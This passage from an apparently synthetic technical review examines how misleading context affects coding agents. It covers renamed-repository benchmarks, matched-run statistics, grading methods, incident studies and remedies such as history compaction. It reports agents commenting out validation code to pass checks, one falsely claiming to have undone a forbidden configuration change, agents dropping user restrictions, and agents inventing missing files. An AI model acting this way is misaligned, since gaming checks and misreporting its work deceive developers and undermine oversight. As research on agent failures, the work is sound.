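| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 → 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 → 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 → 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 4.7 → 26.9 |
| Average of all eight models | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 → 13.2 |

Each of the three changes lowered success on its own, and together they did the most harm.

Li and colleagues also set three groups of new tasks in the rearranged repositories. The agent had to restore a missing file in an import path, identify which of several similar files the program uses, or work out which constant belongs to which name. A fourth group kept the original issues whose known fix changes several files. Average success across the four groups was 25.3%, which the paper contrasts with the original 66.8%.

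That contrast is misleading because most of the new tasks are not bug fixes. Issues that need changes to several files can be compared directly, and the eight models solved an average of 34.8% of them in the original repositories and 17.9% in the rearranged ones.

### Surface cues or weak reasoning across files?

The paper takes these results as evidence that agents are bad at combining information from several files. They could also mean that agents rely on surface cues such as file names and fail when the cues are wrong. However, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models whose runs the team analysed, read more files before their first edit and were more likely to follow one search with another, whereas an agent that blindly trusted file names would open the obvious file, edit it and stop. Counting how many failed patches edited a decoy would show how often a likely-looking file still misled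 the agents.

One test gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a general description of how the repositories had been rearranged, which mentioned the decoys, import paths and data files but not which file to edit or restore. With this description, GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9% at restoring import paths and from 35.9% to 60.6% at finding the right file. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate at finding the right file rose from 59.9% to 84.5%.

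Li and colleagues conclude that the agents had seen the relevant files but couldn't organise what they saw. Their result also fits the missing-fact explanation. GPT-5 still had to follow the import path itself, and it usually managed to once it knew that such paths existed. It evidently had the ability but didn't know that someone had arranged the project unlike any ordinary one. Li and colleagues tested the description only on the new tasks, so it is unclear how much of the loss on ordinary bug fixes it would recover.

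Familiarity with these well-known projects may explain another part of that loss. RepoMirage can't rule this out, because it has no control group of newer issues like the one Chen and colleagues used.

Reasoning across files is hard for models even in ordinary code. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took tests from 14 Python projects, hid the expected value in each and asked seven models to predict it. In the easiest version, the prompt contained only the files the test runs, with their normal names and layout. DeepSeek-R1 did best and was right on the first attempt in 69.1% of 858 cases. GPT-4.1-Mini reached 66.6%.

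The models are from 2025 or earlier and couldn't run the code. The scoring also made them look somewhat worse than they were, because it required an exact match. Some answers failed only because they lacked quotation marks. Among the 200 failures the researchers examined, wrong values were still the most common kind for every model.

One of those wrong answers shows how a name can contribute to an error. The model had to supply the value that a test expects, and it answered `expected_tuples`. The name fits, but the program doesn't create that variable until after that line.

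In a second task, the models had to list all the files that a test runs. DeepSeek-R1 listed few wrong files but found only 36% of the right ones, even when the prompt contained only right files and listing them all would have added no wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that models find the files a test imports directly but miss those it imports indirectly. Models therefore reason poorly across files even without a misleading layout, which probably accounts for some of the performance drops in RepoMirage.

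Wang's team also tried to measure memorisation by changing the tests' inputs, and all seven models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. But the program that wrote the new inputs had instructions to make the tests more complex, so the scores may have dropped only because the questions were harder.

### Would people do any better?

Much of this code is unnatural. A sensible programmer wouldn't give a function the names of an unrelated one or hide a standard library behind four files. Research on programmers supports the objection that people would struggle with such code too. Shen and colleagues summarise findings that descriptive names help people spot some kinds of error faster, depending on the task and their experience. Programmers also look for familiar landmarks in code, known as beacons, such as a swap of two list items, which often marks a sorting routine. A misleading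 beacon can give them a false first impression. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 study by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, whose title states its result.

People thus also rely on names, but these findings concern their speed and first impressions, while the experiments on models score the final answer. A programmer may at first take `sort_ascending` for a sorting function and correct herself at the last line. The models that had to answer CodeCrash's questions in 200 tokens had little room to correct a first reading. The reasoning models, which gave more right answers and took longer over contradictions, behaved more like programmers slowed by a misleading name.

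Researchers would have to give models and people the same altered programs, with the same time and tools, to establish whether models are worse. Shen and colleagues do not claim that the two differ fundamentally.

The objection is strongest against RepoMirage, where a general warning about the strange layout removed much of the difficulty on the new tasks. It is weakest against Face/Off's choice between two descriptions, because three of the four models handled the equally unnatural placeholders almost perfectly.

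Misleading names also arise by accident. Suppose the shop's developers convert all prices to cents but keep a variable called `price_float`. It now holds 1999 for a book that costs 19.99. An agent that trusts the name may format the value with two decimal places and print 1999.00 on the customer's invoice. Face/Off doesn't show how common such names are, because the team designed its confusing names as a stress test, not as a sample of real code.

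## How to tell that context caused a failure

Suppose the shop's agent prints 1999.00 on an invoice. The session log contains several possible causes: the variable `price_float`, an outdated instruction in AGENTS.md to use floats, and the deprecation warning that appears in every test run. The log doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether the agent would have made the same mistake without any of them. To find out, the developer has to change one item and rerun the agent many times.

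### A procedure for matched runs

Matched runs are runs of the same agent on the same task that differ in one piece of context only. With the deprecation warning as the suspect, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect tasks, such as 100 past requests from the project's history. Fix the starting code, the wording of each request, the model version, the harness and its settings.
2. Write the tests before the first run. Cover the new behaviour and also the old behaviour that has to survive.
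3. Check that a correct result would be the same without the warning.
4. Prepare a second version of the context in which neutral text of equal length, such as routine progress messages, replaces the warning.
5. Run every task in both versions, each time in a fresh session. Alternate between the versions, so that a change at the model's provider affects both.
6. Repeat each pair several times.
7. Compare the results task by task. Record refusals, steps and cost as well as passes.

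The harness has to stay fixed because it affects the score by itself. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) cites results from a public benchmark in which changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 percentage points. Conn also recommends tasks on which the score can either rise or fall. If the agent already passes a task every time, removing the warning can't improve the result.

If the agent needs the context item suspected of causing the failure, experimenters have to vary something else, such as by using a placebo control for retries or matched continuations, as in SWE-Shift.

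Deleting an item from the context can also have unintended effects on the test. When Mohammadi and colleagues first tested agents without a written standard, they deleted the document, but every job still included an instruction to reread it. Those runs measured how agents react to a missing file, so the team rebuilt the condition and reported only the new runs.

A deleted fact may also survive elsewhere. In the experiments with hidden integers, the tests contained the expected values, so the team had to hide the tests from the agents. They also chose at random which groups of files would lose their integer. If they had always started with the first group, an agent working in order would have met only broken groups and might have stopped early, and the experiment would then have measured when agents give up.

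### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the team runs each of the 100 tasks once in each version and gets these results:

| | Passes without the warning | Fails without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the warning | 60 | 5 |
| Fails with the warning | 15 | 20 |

The agent passes 65 tasks with the warning and 75 without it, a net loss of 10 percentage points. In 80 tasks the result is the same either way, and these provide no evidence of a difference. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the other 20. If the warning had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5:

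p = 2 × P(*X* ≥ 15) = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

*X* is the number of heads in 20 tosses, and the factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. A test that compared only the totals of 65 and 75 would give a p-value of about 0.12. Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1. The p-value is also about 0.04, but the difference is 35 points. For the shop, an approximate 95% interval for the loss is 1.5 to 18.5 points.

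The result is also fragile, because the p-value would be 0.06 if just one of the 15 tasks had passed in both versions. If the team tests ten harmless suspects, the chance that at least one gets a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 40%. A suspect that falls below 0.05 in a group of ten therefore needs a second experiment with new runs.

### Why one run per task is not enough

Agents often give different results under identical conditions. Mohammadi's team ran thirty combinations of task, agent and condition in two batches on different dates, for a total of 404 trials. In 4.8% of the matched trials, the agent got full marks in one batch but not in the other. This could mean that agents are slightly unreliable on every task, or that they succeed half the time on one task in ten and never vary on the rest.

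Results vary more on other tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, two setups differed only after the first attempt, yet 11.5% of 980 tasks passed that attempt in one setup and failed it in the other. For a second model, 12.7% of 820 tasks did so. The models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness.

At a rate of 4.8%, about five of the shop's 100 tasks would switch between pass and fail by chance. At 12%, about twelve would, six in each direction. The McNemar test allows for this because such changes tend to cancel out. But chance could then account for all five tasks that the agent passed only with the warning, and for a similar number of the 15 it passed only without it. A developer who studies the log of one of those 15 tasks to see how the warning misled the agent may be studying a failure that the warning didn't cause.

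*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent on a Django issue that were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then, by chance, one run searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the issue. Even a neutral change to the prompt could make a run diverge in this way.

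Bjarnason and colleagues found that, across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the score for all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical repeats, depending on the setup. They calculate that at a typical level of variation, a team needs about nine repeats per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and two for a 5-point difference. A score based on 100 tasks varies more than twice as much, so by the same formula the shop's team would need about eight repeats per version to detect a 5-point difference.

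Some current models vary much more between runs than others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), the overall grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 varied about six times as much as that of Claude Fable 5, although three runs per model give only a rough estimate. The variation can be concentrated in certain tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports running a mid-range model five times on each of 32 scenarios with the same setup. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

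By repeating runs, the team can start to judge individual tasks. If the agent passes a task in all five runs without the warning and in none of the five with it, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008). Four passes without the warning and one with it would be much weaker evidence (p = 0.21).

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so counting five runs of 100 tasks as 500 results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) describes two sound ways to combine repeats. The researchers ran 43 tasks three times per condition, counted a task as passed if at least two runs succeeded, and applied the McNemar test to these per-task results (p = 0.031). They also used all the runs in a permutation test, which randomly swaps the condition labels within each task and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one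 (p = 0.034).

If ten of the 15 harmed tasks involve the same invoice module, they may reflect a single weakness. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) therefore includes a second analysis that averages the differences within each repository before testing them.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that an item is harmless. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude passed 24 of 45 runs without a context file and 25 of 45 with one that was always loaded. But these runs covered only 15 tasks, so the file could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. To show that the warning is harmless, the shop's team would have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, then collect enough data for the whole 95% interval to lie within that limit.

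### What session logs can't show

The logs of past sessions may not be enough to find the cause, although using them would take less work. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a measure based on which files an agent had read, and it predicted success on SWE-bench Verified no better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure, was about 0.49, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

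One likely reason is that the measure counts a fact as missing if the agent knows it from training and never reads it. A simulation confirmed the problem. In 124 runs, every necessary fact was available from either reading or memory, and 119 of them succeeded, yet the measure still counted facts as missing.

The measure also failed when agents replaced deleted files with invented ones. It gave a perfect score of 1.000 although none of the needed facts existed, because it counted files the agents had written themselves. Excluding those files reduced the score to 0.000. Attempts to read the missing files rose from 5.5 to 10 to 13 as the team removed more facts, so an agent can appear most diligent in a log when it has the least information.

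Some activity never appears in the log. For example, if an agent edits files through a script it wrote, the harness records one command and none of the individual edits. Some runs also had no edit to score, including about 60% of those in which every needed fact was missing.

The same team's earlier results show that such measures can mislead. One version of the score had an AUC above 0.92 because part of the score depended on the outcome it was meant to predict. In another test, the score seemed to distinguish a lean repository from a cluttered one, with an AUC of 0.83 over 12 runs. When the team repeated the test with 20 runs per repository, the AUC fell to 0.55, and they withdrew the claim.

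Logs are more useful for ruling out a possible cause than for confirming one. If the warning never appeared in a session, it can't have misled the agent there, but a log that contains the warning doesn't show what effect it had. Activation probes, which look for signs of a conflict inside the model, aren't yet reliable enough to show this either.

### Four ways to grade a run

The comparison also depends on how the team decides whether a run succeeded.

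| Grader | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | What the program does in chosen cases | Untested behaviour, unnecessary edits, broken instructions |
| Pattern checks | Whether certain text or structure appears in the code | Whether the code works, correct code in another form |
| Model judge | Whether the work fits a written description | Errors that the judge makes too |
| Agent's own report | What the agent claims | Anything it overlooked or described falsely |

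Tests written for a new feature often leave out behaviour that the agent should preserve. In the Django case from SWE-Shift, all 39 original tests passed after the agent had deleted a colleague's work. In the shop, the existing tests may cover only dollars, so an agent could break every yen invoice and still pass them all. The team should add yen tests first and confirm that the current code passes them. It can also plant a few bugs to see whether the tests catch them.

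Conn recommends reporting new tests passed separately from old tests that still pass. An agent that changes nothing still passes every old test, so a combined score would overstate its progress. The share of new tests passed also distinguishes a nearly finished feature from no progress, but it isn't the percentage of work done, since several tests may check the same thing.

An agent can also satisfy a check without solving the problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that removed type errors by commenting out the validation code that caused them.

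Pattern checks are fast and give the same result every time. Saebo and colleagues tested whether an agent repeated an identity check by searching its code for `auth_client.validate_token(`. Code that makes the call but ignores the result would pass this test. Even so, the team found pattern checks more reliable than their model judge, which recognised intentional violations inconsistently. The two methods also measured different things. For Grok Code Fast 1, the pattern check found some violations in all four versions of the user-data experiment, while the judge found deliberate violations in only one.

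That team left refusals unscored, which is reasonable for measuring violations but can distort a comparison. If the suspect item makes the agent refuse the hardest tasks, the version with that item is scored on an easier set of tasks. The results should therefore list refusals in their own column.

Model judges can assess qualities that are hard to express as a test, such as whether an edit was larger than necessary, but they make mistakes. GPT-5 mini erred on 8.6% of examples in the experiments on library changes. If a judge errs at that rate on both good and bad results in both versions, a true difference of 10 points between the versions shrinks to about 8.3. Unequal errors are worse because they can make the versions appear to differ when they don't. For instance, a function name that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. The team should hide from the judge which version it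 is grading and have people check a sample from each.

Judges aren't necessarily the main source of random variation, though. In *AgentLens*'s repeated runs, formal verification of whether the agent had completed the task accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score.

An agent's own report is the weakest evidence of success. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to only add new code, but it changed a configuration file, and the system no longer started. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the change, but the change was still there. A developer can check such a claim by looking at the differences between the files.

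An agent's explanation of its mistake is no more reliable. After another failure, an agent wrote that it had "tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it". The agent generated that explanation after a complaint, and it doesn't establish what caused the original error.

### What incident reports can establish

Al Hasan and Biswas collected these cases from public GitHub issues, where users report software problems. They began with 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which ones described safety failures in ordinary use, which left 789. The first author and two annotators then read these and confirmed 547.

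The first author drew up failure categories from earlier research and from 118 of the issues. The two annotators practised on 100 issues and then independently labelled test sets of 30 and 39. Their labels agreed almost perfectly with the first author's, with Cohen's kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement). An incident could have several labels.

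The most common contributing factor was "instruction prioritization failure", which the researchers assigned to 244 incidents (44.6%). It means that the agent pursued the main task but dropped a restriction, such as a ban on changing the database. In another 105 incidents (19.2%), the agent failed to retrieve the current state of the project. In one, the agent relied on an eight-day-old CLAUDE.md file, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it.

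The 44.6% is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents drop restrictions. Calculating that rate would require the number of sessions in which users set a restriction, including those where nothing went wrong. Public reports also overrepresent severe and visible failures and popular tools such as Claude Code. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but that could be because developers often use agents for these jobs.

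Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports of agents forgetting earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Agents may have improved, or users may have stopped reporting a familiar problem. Al Hasan and Biswas note that the reports don't consistently record the model version.

The labels also do not prove causes. The reports often omit the user's exact request and rarely include a full record of the session, and nobody reran the same task without the suspected cause. High agreement between annotators shows only that they applied the categories consistently, and the categories could still misdescribe what happened inside the model. "Instruction prioritization failure" nearly restates the outcome, because the main evidence for it is that the agent broke an instruction. An agent could also break an instruction because compaction removed it from the context,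 because something else in the context contradicted it, or because the agent lacked the skill to follow it.

Al Hasan and Biswas made a first attempt to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the harness, the software around it. They attributed nine of 15 incidents to the model and six to the harness, and they call this result preliminary.

Incident reports can still suggest possible causes. The developer whose agent trusted the old CLAUDE.md could restore the project to its state at the time and repeat the request with the old file, with a corrected one, and with neutral text of equal length. If the agent repeatedly proposes deleting the login code, but only when it has the old file, that is evidence that the old file was a cause.

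## Ways to reduce these failures

Once matched runs show that the deprecation warning distracts the shop's agent, the developer can silence the warning. Other causes are harder to remove. The agent has to read `cart.py` even if it tends to copy the file's old floats, and a long session contains dozens of items that nobody will test one by one. Remedies for these cases change what enters the context, what stays in it, how the work is divided, what the agent must report, or how the model is trained. Many of these remedies can also leave the agent without a fact it needs.

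### Choosing what enters the context

The easiest remedies are single sentences added to the instructions. Telling agents to follow the code rather than outdated documentation reversed most of their choices in Xu and Wu's experiment, and asking models to keep the original code made their edits smaller. The first instruction can backfire when a team has just written down a new convention, and the second when a request calls for broad changes.

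A tool can also shorten repository files as the agent opens them, as *SWE-Pruner* (2026) does. This is different from compressing the record of what the agent has already done. Pruning could reduce distraction from code the agent would otherwise have to read. But it could also leave the model with the right file and without the lines it needs to change, a problem Adkins and Trapaidze found with broad search results.

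### Review comments that quote the code

When a developer reviews an agent's work, her comments become part of its context. She can list the changes she wants or attach each comment to the line it concerns. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared the two forms on 36 synthetic R scripts. Each script had two to five known flaws, and the longest had over 1,000 lines. In June and July 2026, seven models attempted every script 13 times with each form of feedback.

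For one script, the plain list asked for group medians to be changed to means. The anchored version made the same request but also gave the line number and quoted the line that computed the median. Anchored comments raised the share of correct scripts by 9.2 to 30.6 percentage points for four of the five smaller models, which ran on a local computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct every time with either form, but on files over 100 lines, anchored comments made its answers 34% shorter and those of Claude Sonnet 5 74% shorter. On smaller files, they made Opus's edits about 14% more expensive because both the request and the answer were longer.

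The anchored comments were also more detailed and usually contained the replacement code, so in October Lamberti varied the wording and the format separately on the 18 largest files. Adding only the quoted line to a plain list raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B by 50 points, while adding only the line number made no clear difference for any local model.

Part of this gain may come from easier copying. To edit a large file, the models had to reproduce exactly the lines they wanted to replace, and a quoted line gives them text to copy. Qwen2.5-Coder failed 66 times with the plain list because its copy matched nothing in the file, but it never failed this way with anchored comments. The quotes also seem to have helped models find the right code. Across the local models, the number of runs that produced a working script with the wrong changes fell from 199 with the plain list to 18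 with anchored comments, out of 1,170 runs each.

This reliance on the quote does harm when the quote is wrong. Lamberti moved each line number and quote five lines down, usually into a neighbouring function, and left the comment's text unchanged.

| Model | Correct with accurate anchors | Correct with anchors five lines off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100.0% | 31.5% |
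| Gemma 4 26B | 45.5% | 0.0% |

The models edited the quoted line even though the comment described different code. Opus still got the scripts right but wrote 374% more tokens. Sonnet's success rate fell by about 60 percentage points, and in 25 of 49 runs it changed the result of a neighbouring block. The Claude figures are exploratory because Lamberti compared them with runs from three months earlier.

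A reviewer who clicks on the wrong line would make this mistake. The experiment doesn't cover code that has shifted since the review, where the quote is right and only the line number is wrong. Since line numbers alone made so little difference, the agent would probably follow the quote.

### Removing old tool output

Tool output makes up most of what accumulates during a session. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study from JetBrains Research and the Technical University of Munich, found that it accounted for about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in preliminary runs. The study compared two ways of shrinking the history, both of which keep the system prompt and the user's request.

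The first is masking, in which the harness replaces old tool output with a short placeholder and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands. If *o*ᵢ is the output from turn *i*, *t* is the current turn and *M* is the number of recent outputs to keep, the model sees

*o*ᵢ′ = placeholder if *i* < *t* − *M*, and *o*ᵢ otherwise

With *M* = 10, an agent at turn 15 sees the output of turns 5 to 14 in full and placeholders for turns 1 to 4. If the shop's agent opened `invoice.py` at turn 3, it can still see that it opened the file, but has to open it again to read the contents.

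Summarising takes more steps:

1. The harness lets 31 turns accumulate.
2. It sends the oldest 21 to a language model with instructions to summarise them.
3. It replaces those turns with the summary and keeps the last ten in full.
4. When another 21 turns have accumulated, it summarises them together with the old summary.

Summarizing keeps the context's length within a fixed range, while masking lets it keep growing slowly. But if a summary leaves out a fact, the next one can't include it unless the agent finds it again.

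The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that agents solved in the harness SWE-agent, with the average cost per issue.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
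| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

Both methods cut the cost by about half in four of the five setups, but they did much less to reduce distraction. The only significant changes in success were two drops for Gemini with reasoning, so most of these agents did about as well with the old output as without it.

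Qwen3-Coder also took 15% more turns with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Masking has to be tuned to the harness. A window of ten turns worked best in SWE-agent but drastically lowered success in OpenHands, which keeps failed retries in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes them. In a test on 50 issues in OpenHands, masking again matched summaries after tuning.

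More recent experiments also find little difference between the methods. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods in the harness OpenCode on long jobs such as replicating research papers. None reliably beat ordinary summaries, and some lowered scores. When the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed about the same. The experiment used only a few tasks and ran each twice, so it could have missed modest gains. However, *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports a gain on command-line tasks, from 55.45% with a harness's built-in summaries to 61.42% with its own method.

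AI laboratories also recommend such methods. Anthropic's API lets developers summarise an agent's history or clear old tool results. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that clearing tool results alone improved performance on an internal evaluation by 29%. That evaluation tested search agents, so it is weak evidence about coding agents.

How often to summarise is less clear. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) capped the context at between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks. Success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. But in Salle's experiment, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers when summaries came at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when they came at 260,000 or later. The two experiments used different tasks. Belcak's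 harness also put the original task back into the context with each summary, while Salle's relied on the summary to restate it.

### Rules lost in summaries

That design let Salle and colleagues check what the summaries preserved. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it could not copy the original, it could not use the internet, and its version had to be original work. Despite instructions to keep constraints, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

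The team also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for features, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to touch. In the shop, "store prices in cents" would probably survive, while "don't change the tax module" might not. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't show what the user told it not to change.

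These figures come from a language model that judged whether each rule survived summarization. A different judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. The figures also don't show that the lost rules led to violations. In the rebuilding tasks, the agents that cheated started doing so before the first summary, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in the summary.

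The simplest remedy is to keep the user's messages word for word and summarise only the rest. This would also keep requirements the user later withdrew, so the harness should keep the messages in order. Giving the agent a file with the complete history seems less effective. In Salle's experiment, it didn't improve any model's results on the research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

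### Fresh sessions and written plans

A developer can also discard the conversation on purpose and give a new session only a written plan. This removes failed attempts and withdrawn requirements that the agent might otherwise anchor on. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe how the cloud communications company Infobip does this:

- *Research*: the agent explores the project without editing it. The developer keeps her opinions to herself so that the agent doesn't anchor on them, and checks the findings.
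- *Planning*: the two discuss an approach, and she writes down only the decisions that survive.
- *Task definition*: each task gets a goal, the relevant code, its dependencies, and a way to check the result.
- *Implementation*: each task runs in a fresh session. A log, the list of tasks and the version history carry the state of the work from one session to the next.

If a task turns out to be badly defined, the developer corrects the definition instead of patching the code. The team reports no measurements of whether the workflow helps.

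In the closest experiment, an extreme version of the idea, Belcak and colleagues had the agent take one action and write down the state of its work. The harness then discarded the conversation and started a new one with only the task and those notes.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | New context after each action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% |
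| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% |

Written notes can evidently replace most of a conversation. The differences are small enough to be chance, given how much results varied when Bjarnason and colleagues repeated identical runs. There is also little evidence that old material hurt these agents' performance, although lost facts may have cancelled out any benefit from removing it. There may not have been much to remove, because the typical session with full history peaked at only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens.

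A plan is riskier than these notes when it omits something that exists nowhere else. Suppose the developer mentions during planning that yen prices should stay whole, but the plan contains only the instruction "convert all prices to cents". The new session has the code and the plan, and neither contains the exception. In Mohammadi and colleagues' terms, *D* is now 1, and their experiments with hidden integers suggest that the agent will do everything correctly except the part that depends on the missing fact. If the plan instead omits the location of the tax function, the agent only has to search for it. A plan should therefore first record what an agent can't learn from the project, such as the user's exceptions, outside requirements and the reasons for rejecting an approach.

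### Splitting the work among subagents

A main agent can assign parts of a job to subagents, which are separate runs of the model, each with its own context. This keeps the test output and failed attempts from one part out of the context for the others, but a subagent may then lack facts from the rest of the job.

Mohammadi and colleagues saw a hint of this in the tightly coupled Pydantic migration with cluttered files, where Codex CLI succeeded in 2 of 6 runs with subagents and all 3 with a single agent. On a comparison job of twelve fixes in independent modules, Codex and Claude Code each succeeded in all three runs with subagents and all three with a single agent. Claude Code finished that job 30% faster with subagents.

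The pattern makes sense, but it rests on very few runs. Codex completed the coupled migration in five of nine attempts, including all three single-agent runs. If the five successes had been spread at random across the nine attempts, there would have been a 12% chance of all three single-agent runs succeeding. Claude's results add little support because it rarely completed the migration either way.

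Mohammadi's team calls one likely cause a handoff gap, meaning that the main agent has a current fact but never passes it on. In the shop, the main agent may know that `cart.py` now returns cents but not tell the subagent it assigns to `invoice.py`. It is safer to divide the work so that the parts share few facts, and to include those facts in each assignment.

### Making the agent report gaps

If an agent reports that a fact is missing, a developer can supply it before the agent goes wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every hidden integer and found that whether the agent reports the gap depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus always reported it, while Codex CLI and the harness opencode never did. Haiku reported it in one of eight trials and invented the missing file in three. In a separate set of 96 trials, Haiku reported the gap 13.5% of the time, so its low rate in the first set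 was not a fluke.

An explicit instruction might help. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI rarely named conflicts between the user's file and the code until the file asked it to, and then it always did. But the experiment didn't test missing facts, which may be harder for an agent to notice than a conflict between two visible texts. Asking for such reports could also produce false alarms, which a developer may soon learn to ignore.

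Mohammadi's team proposes a stricter form of report. Before each edit, the agent would name the facts it relies on and the file version each came from. For `invoice.py`, it might state that `cart.py` returns cents, according to version 3 of that file. If another agent has since saved version 4, the harness can require the agent to reread the file before allowing the edit. The harness would also have to check the statements, because an agent could still name facts it didn't use or cite a file it invented. Files the agent wrote itself shouldn't count as sources. The team hasn't tested whether these reports prevent errors.

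Asking an agent to review its own code is a weaker check. In code for new library versions, this kind of review helped least with deprecated functions, where old habits are most likely to cause errors.

### Training

Training could reduce the need for such instructions. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to decide when to summarise its history, for example after finding a bug and before fixing it. With only rules in the prompt, the untrained model rarely summarised before it had to.

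The team let the model work on coding tasks while a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, reviewed each step. If the model summarised at a bad moment, left out something important or then ignored its own summary, the reviewer replaced that step before it took effect. Training on 1,052 of these corrected runs raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 30.4% to 32.2%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only patches that passed the tests raised it to 39.6%. Forcing the untrained model to summarise at 16,000 tokens lowered its success to 28.8%.

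Not all of the 9.2-point gain can be counted as reduced distraction, because the reinforcement learning also gave the model practice at fixing bugs. The trained model did worse when Zhang and colleagues ran it with its summaries ignored. This suggests that the summaries helped, but a model trained to work from summaries may also do badly without them because it isn't used to working that way. Giving the same training to a model that can't summarise would separate the effect of summarising from the effect of practice.

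The evidence for training remedies is thin. Rewards for small edits and practice on renamed code also worked in earlier experiments, but those experiments used small models and short functions. None of these three methods was tested on outdated instruction files or library versions. Training on the instruction hierarchy might even make outdated files more harmful. If Xu and Wu are right about why agents follow such files, a model that ranks instructions more strictly will be more likely to follow an old rule instead of the current code.

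### Matching the remedy to the symptom

The tests in the table need repeated runs, and each remedy needs the same check afterwards.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works on an unrelated warning or file | Replace the item with neutral text | Silence or remove the item |
| Retries repeat a failed program | Retry with and without the failed code | Start again without it, if the tests are good enough to choose a result |
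| The agent keeps a withdrawn requirement | Give only the final request in a fresh session | New session with a complete written plan |
| The agent follows an outdated rule | Correct the rule and repeat the task | Correct the file and keep it current |
| The agent rewrites too much | Add a request to preserve existing code | Name what has to stay the same |
| The agent calls an old library function | Repeat with current documentation | Supply the documentation and search for the old name |
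| The agent misreads a function | Rename it consistently | Keep the accurate name |
| The agent breaks a ban late in a session | Restore the ban after the summary | Keep the user's messages word for word |
| The agent invents a value | Add the missing fact | Supply the fact and ask the agent to report gaps |
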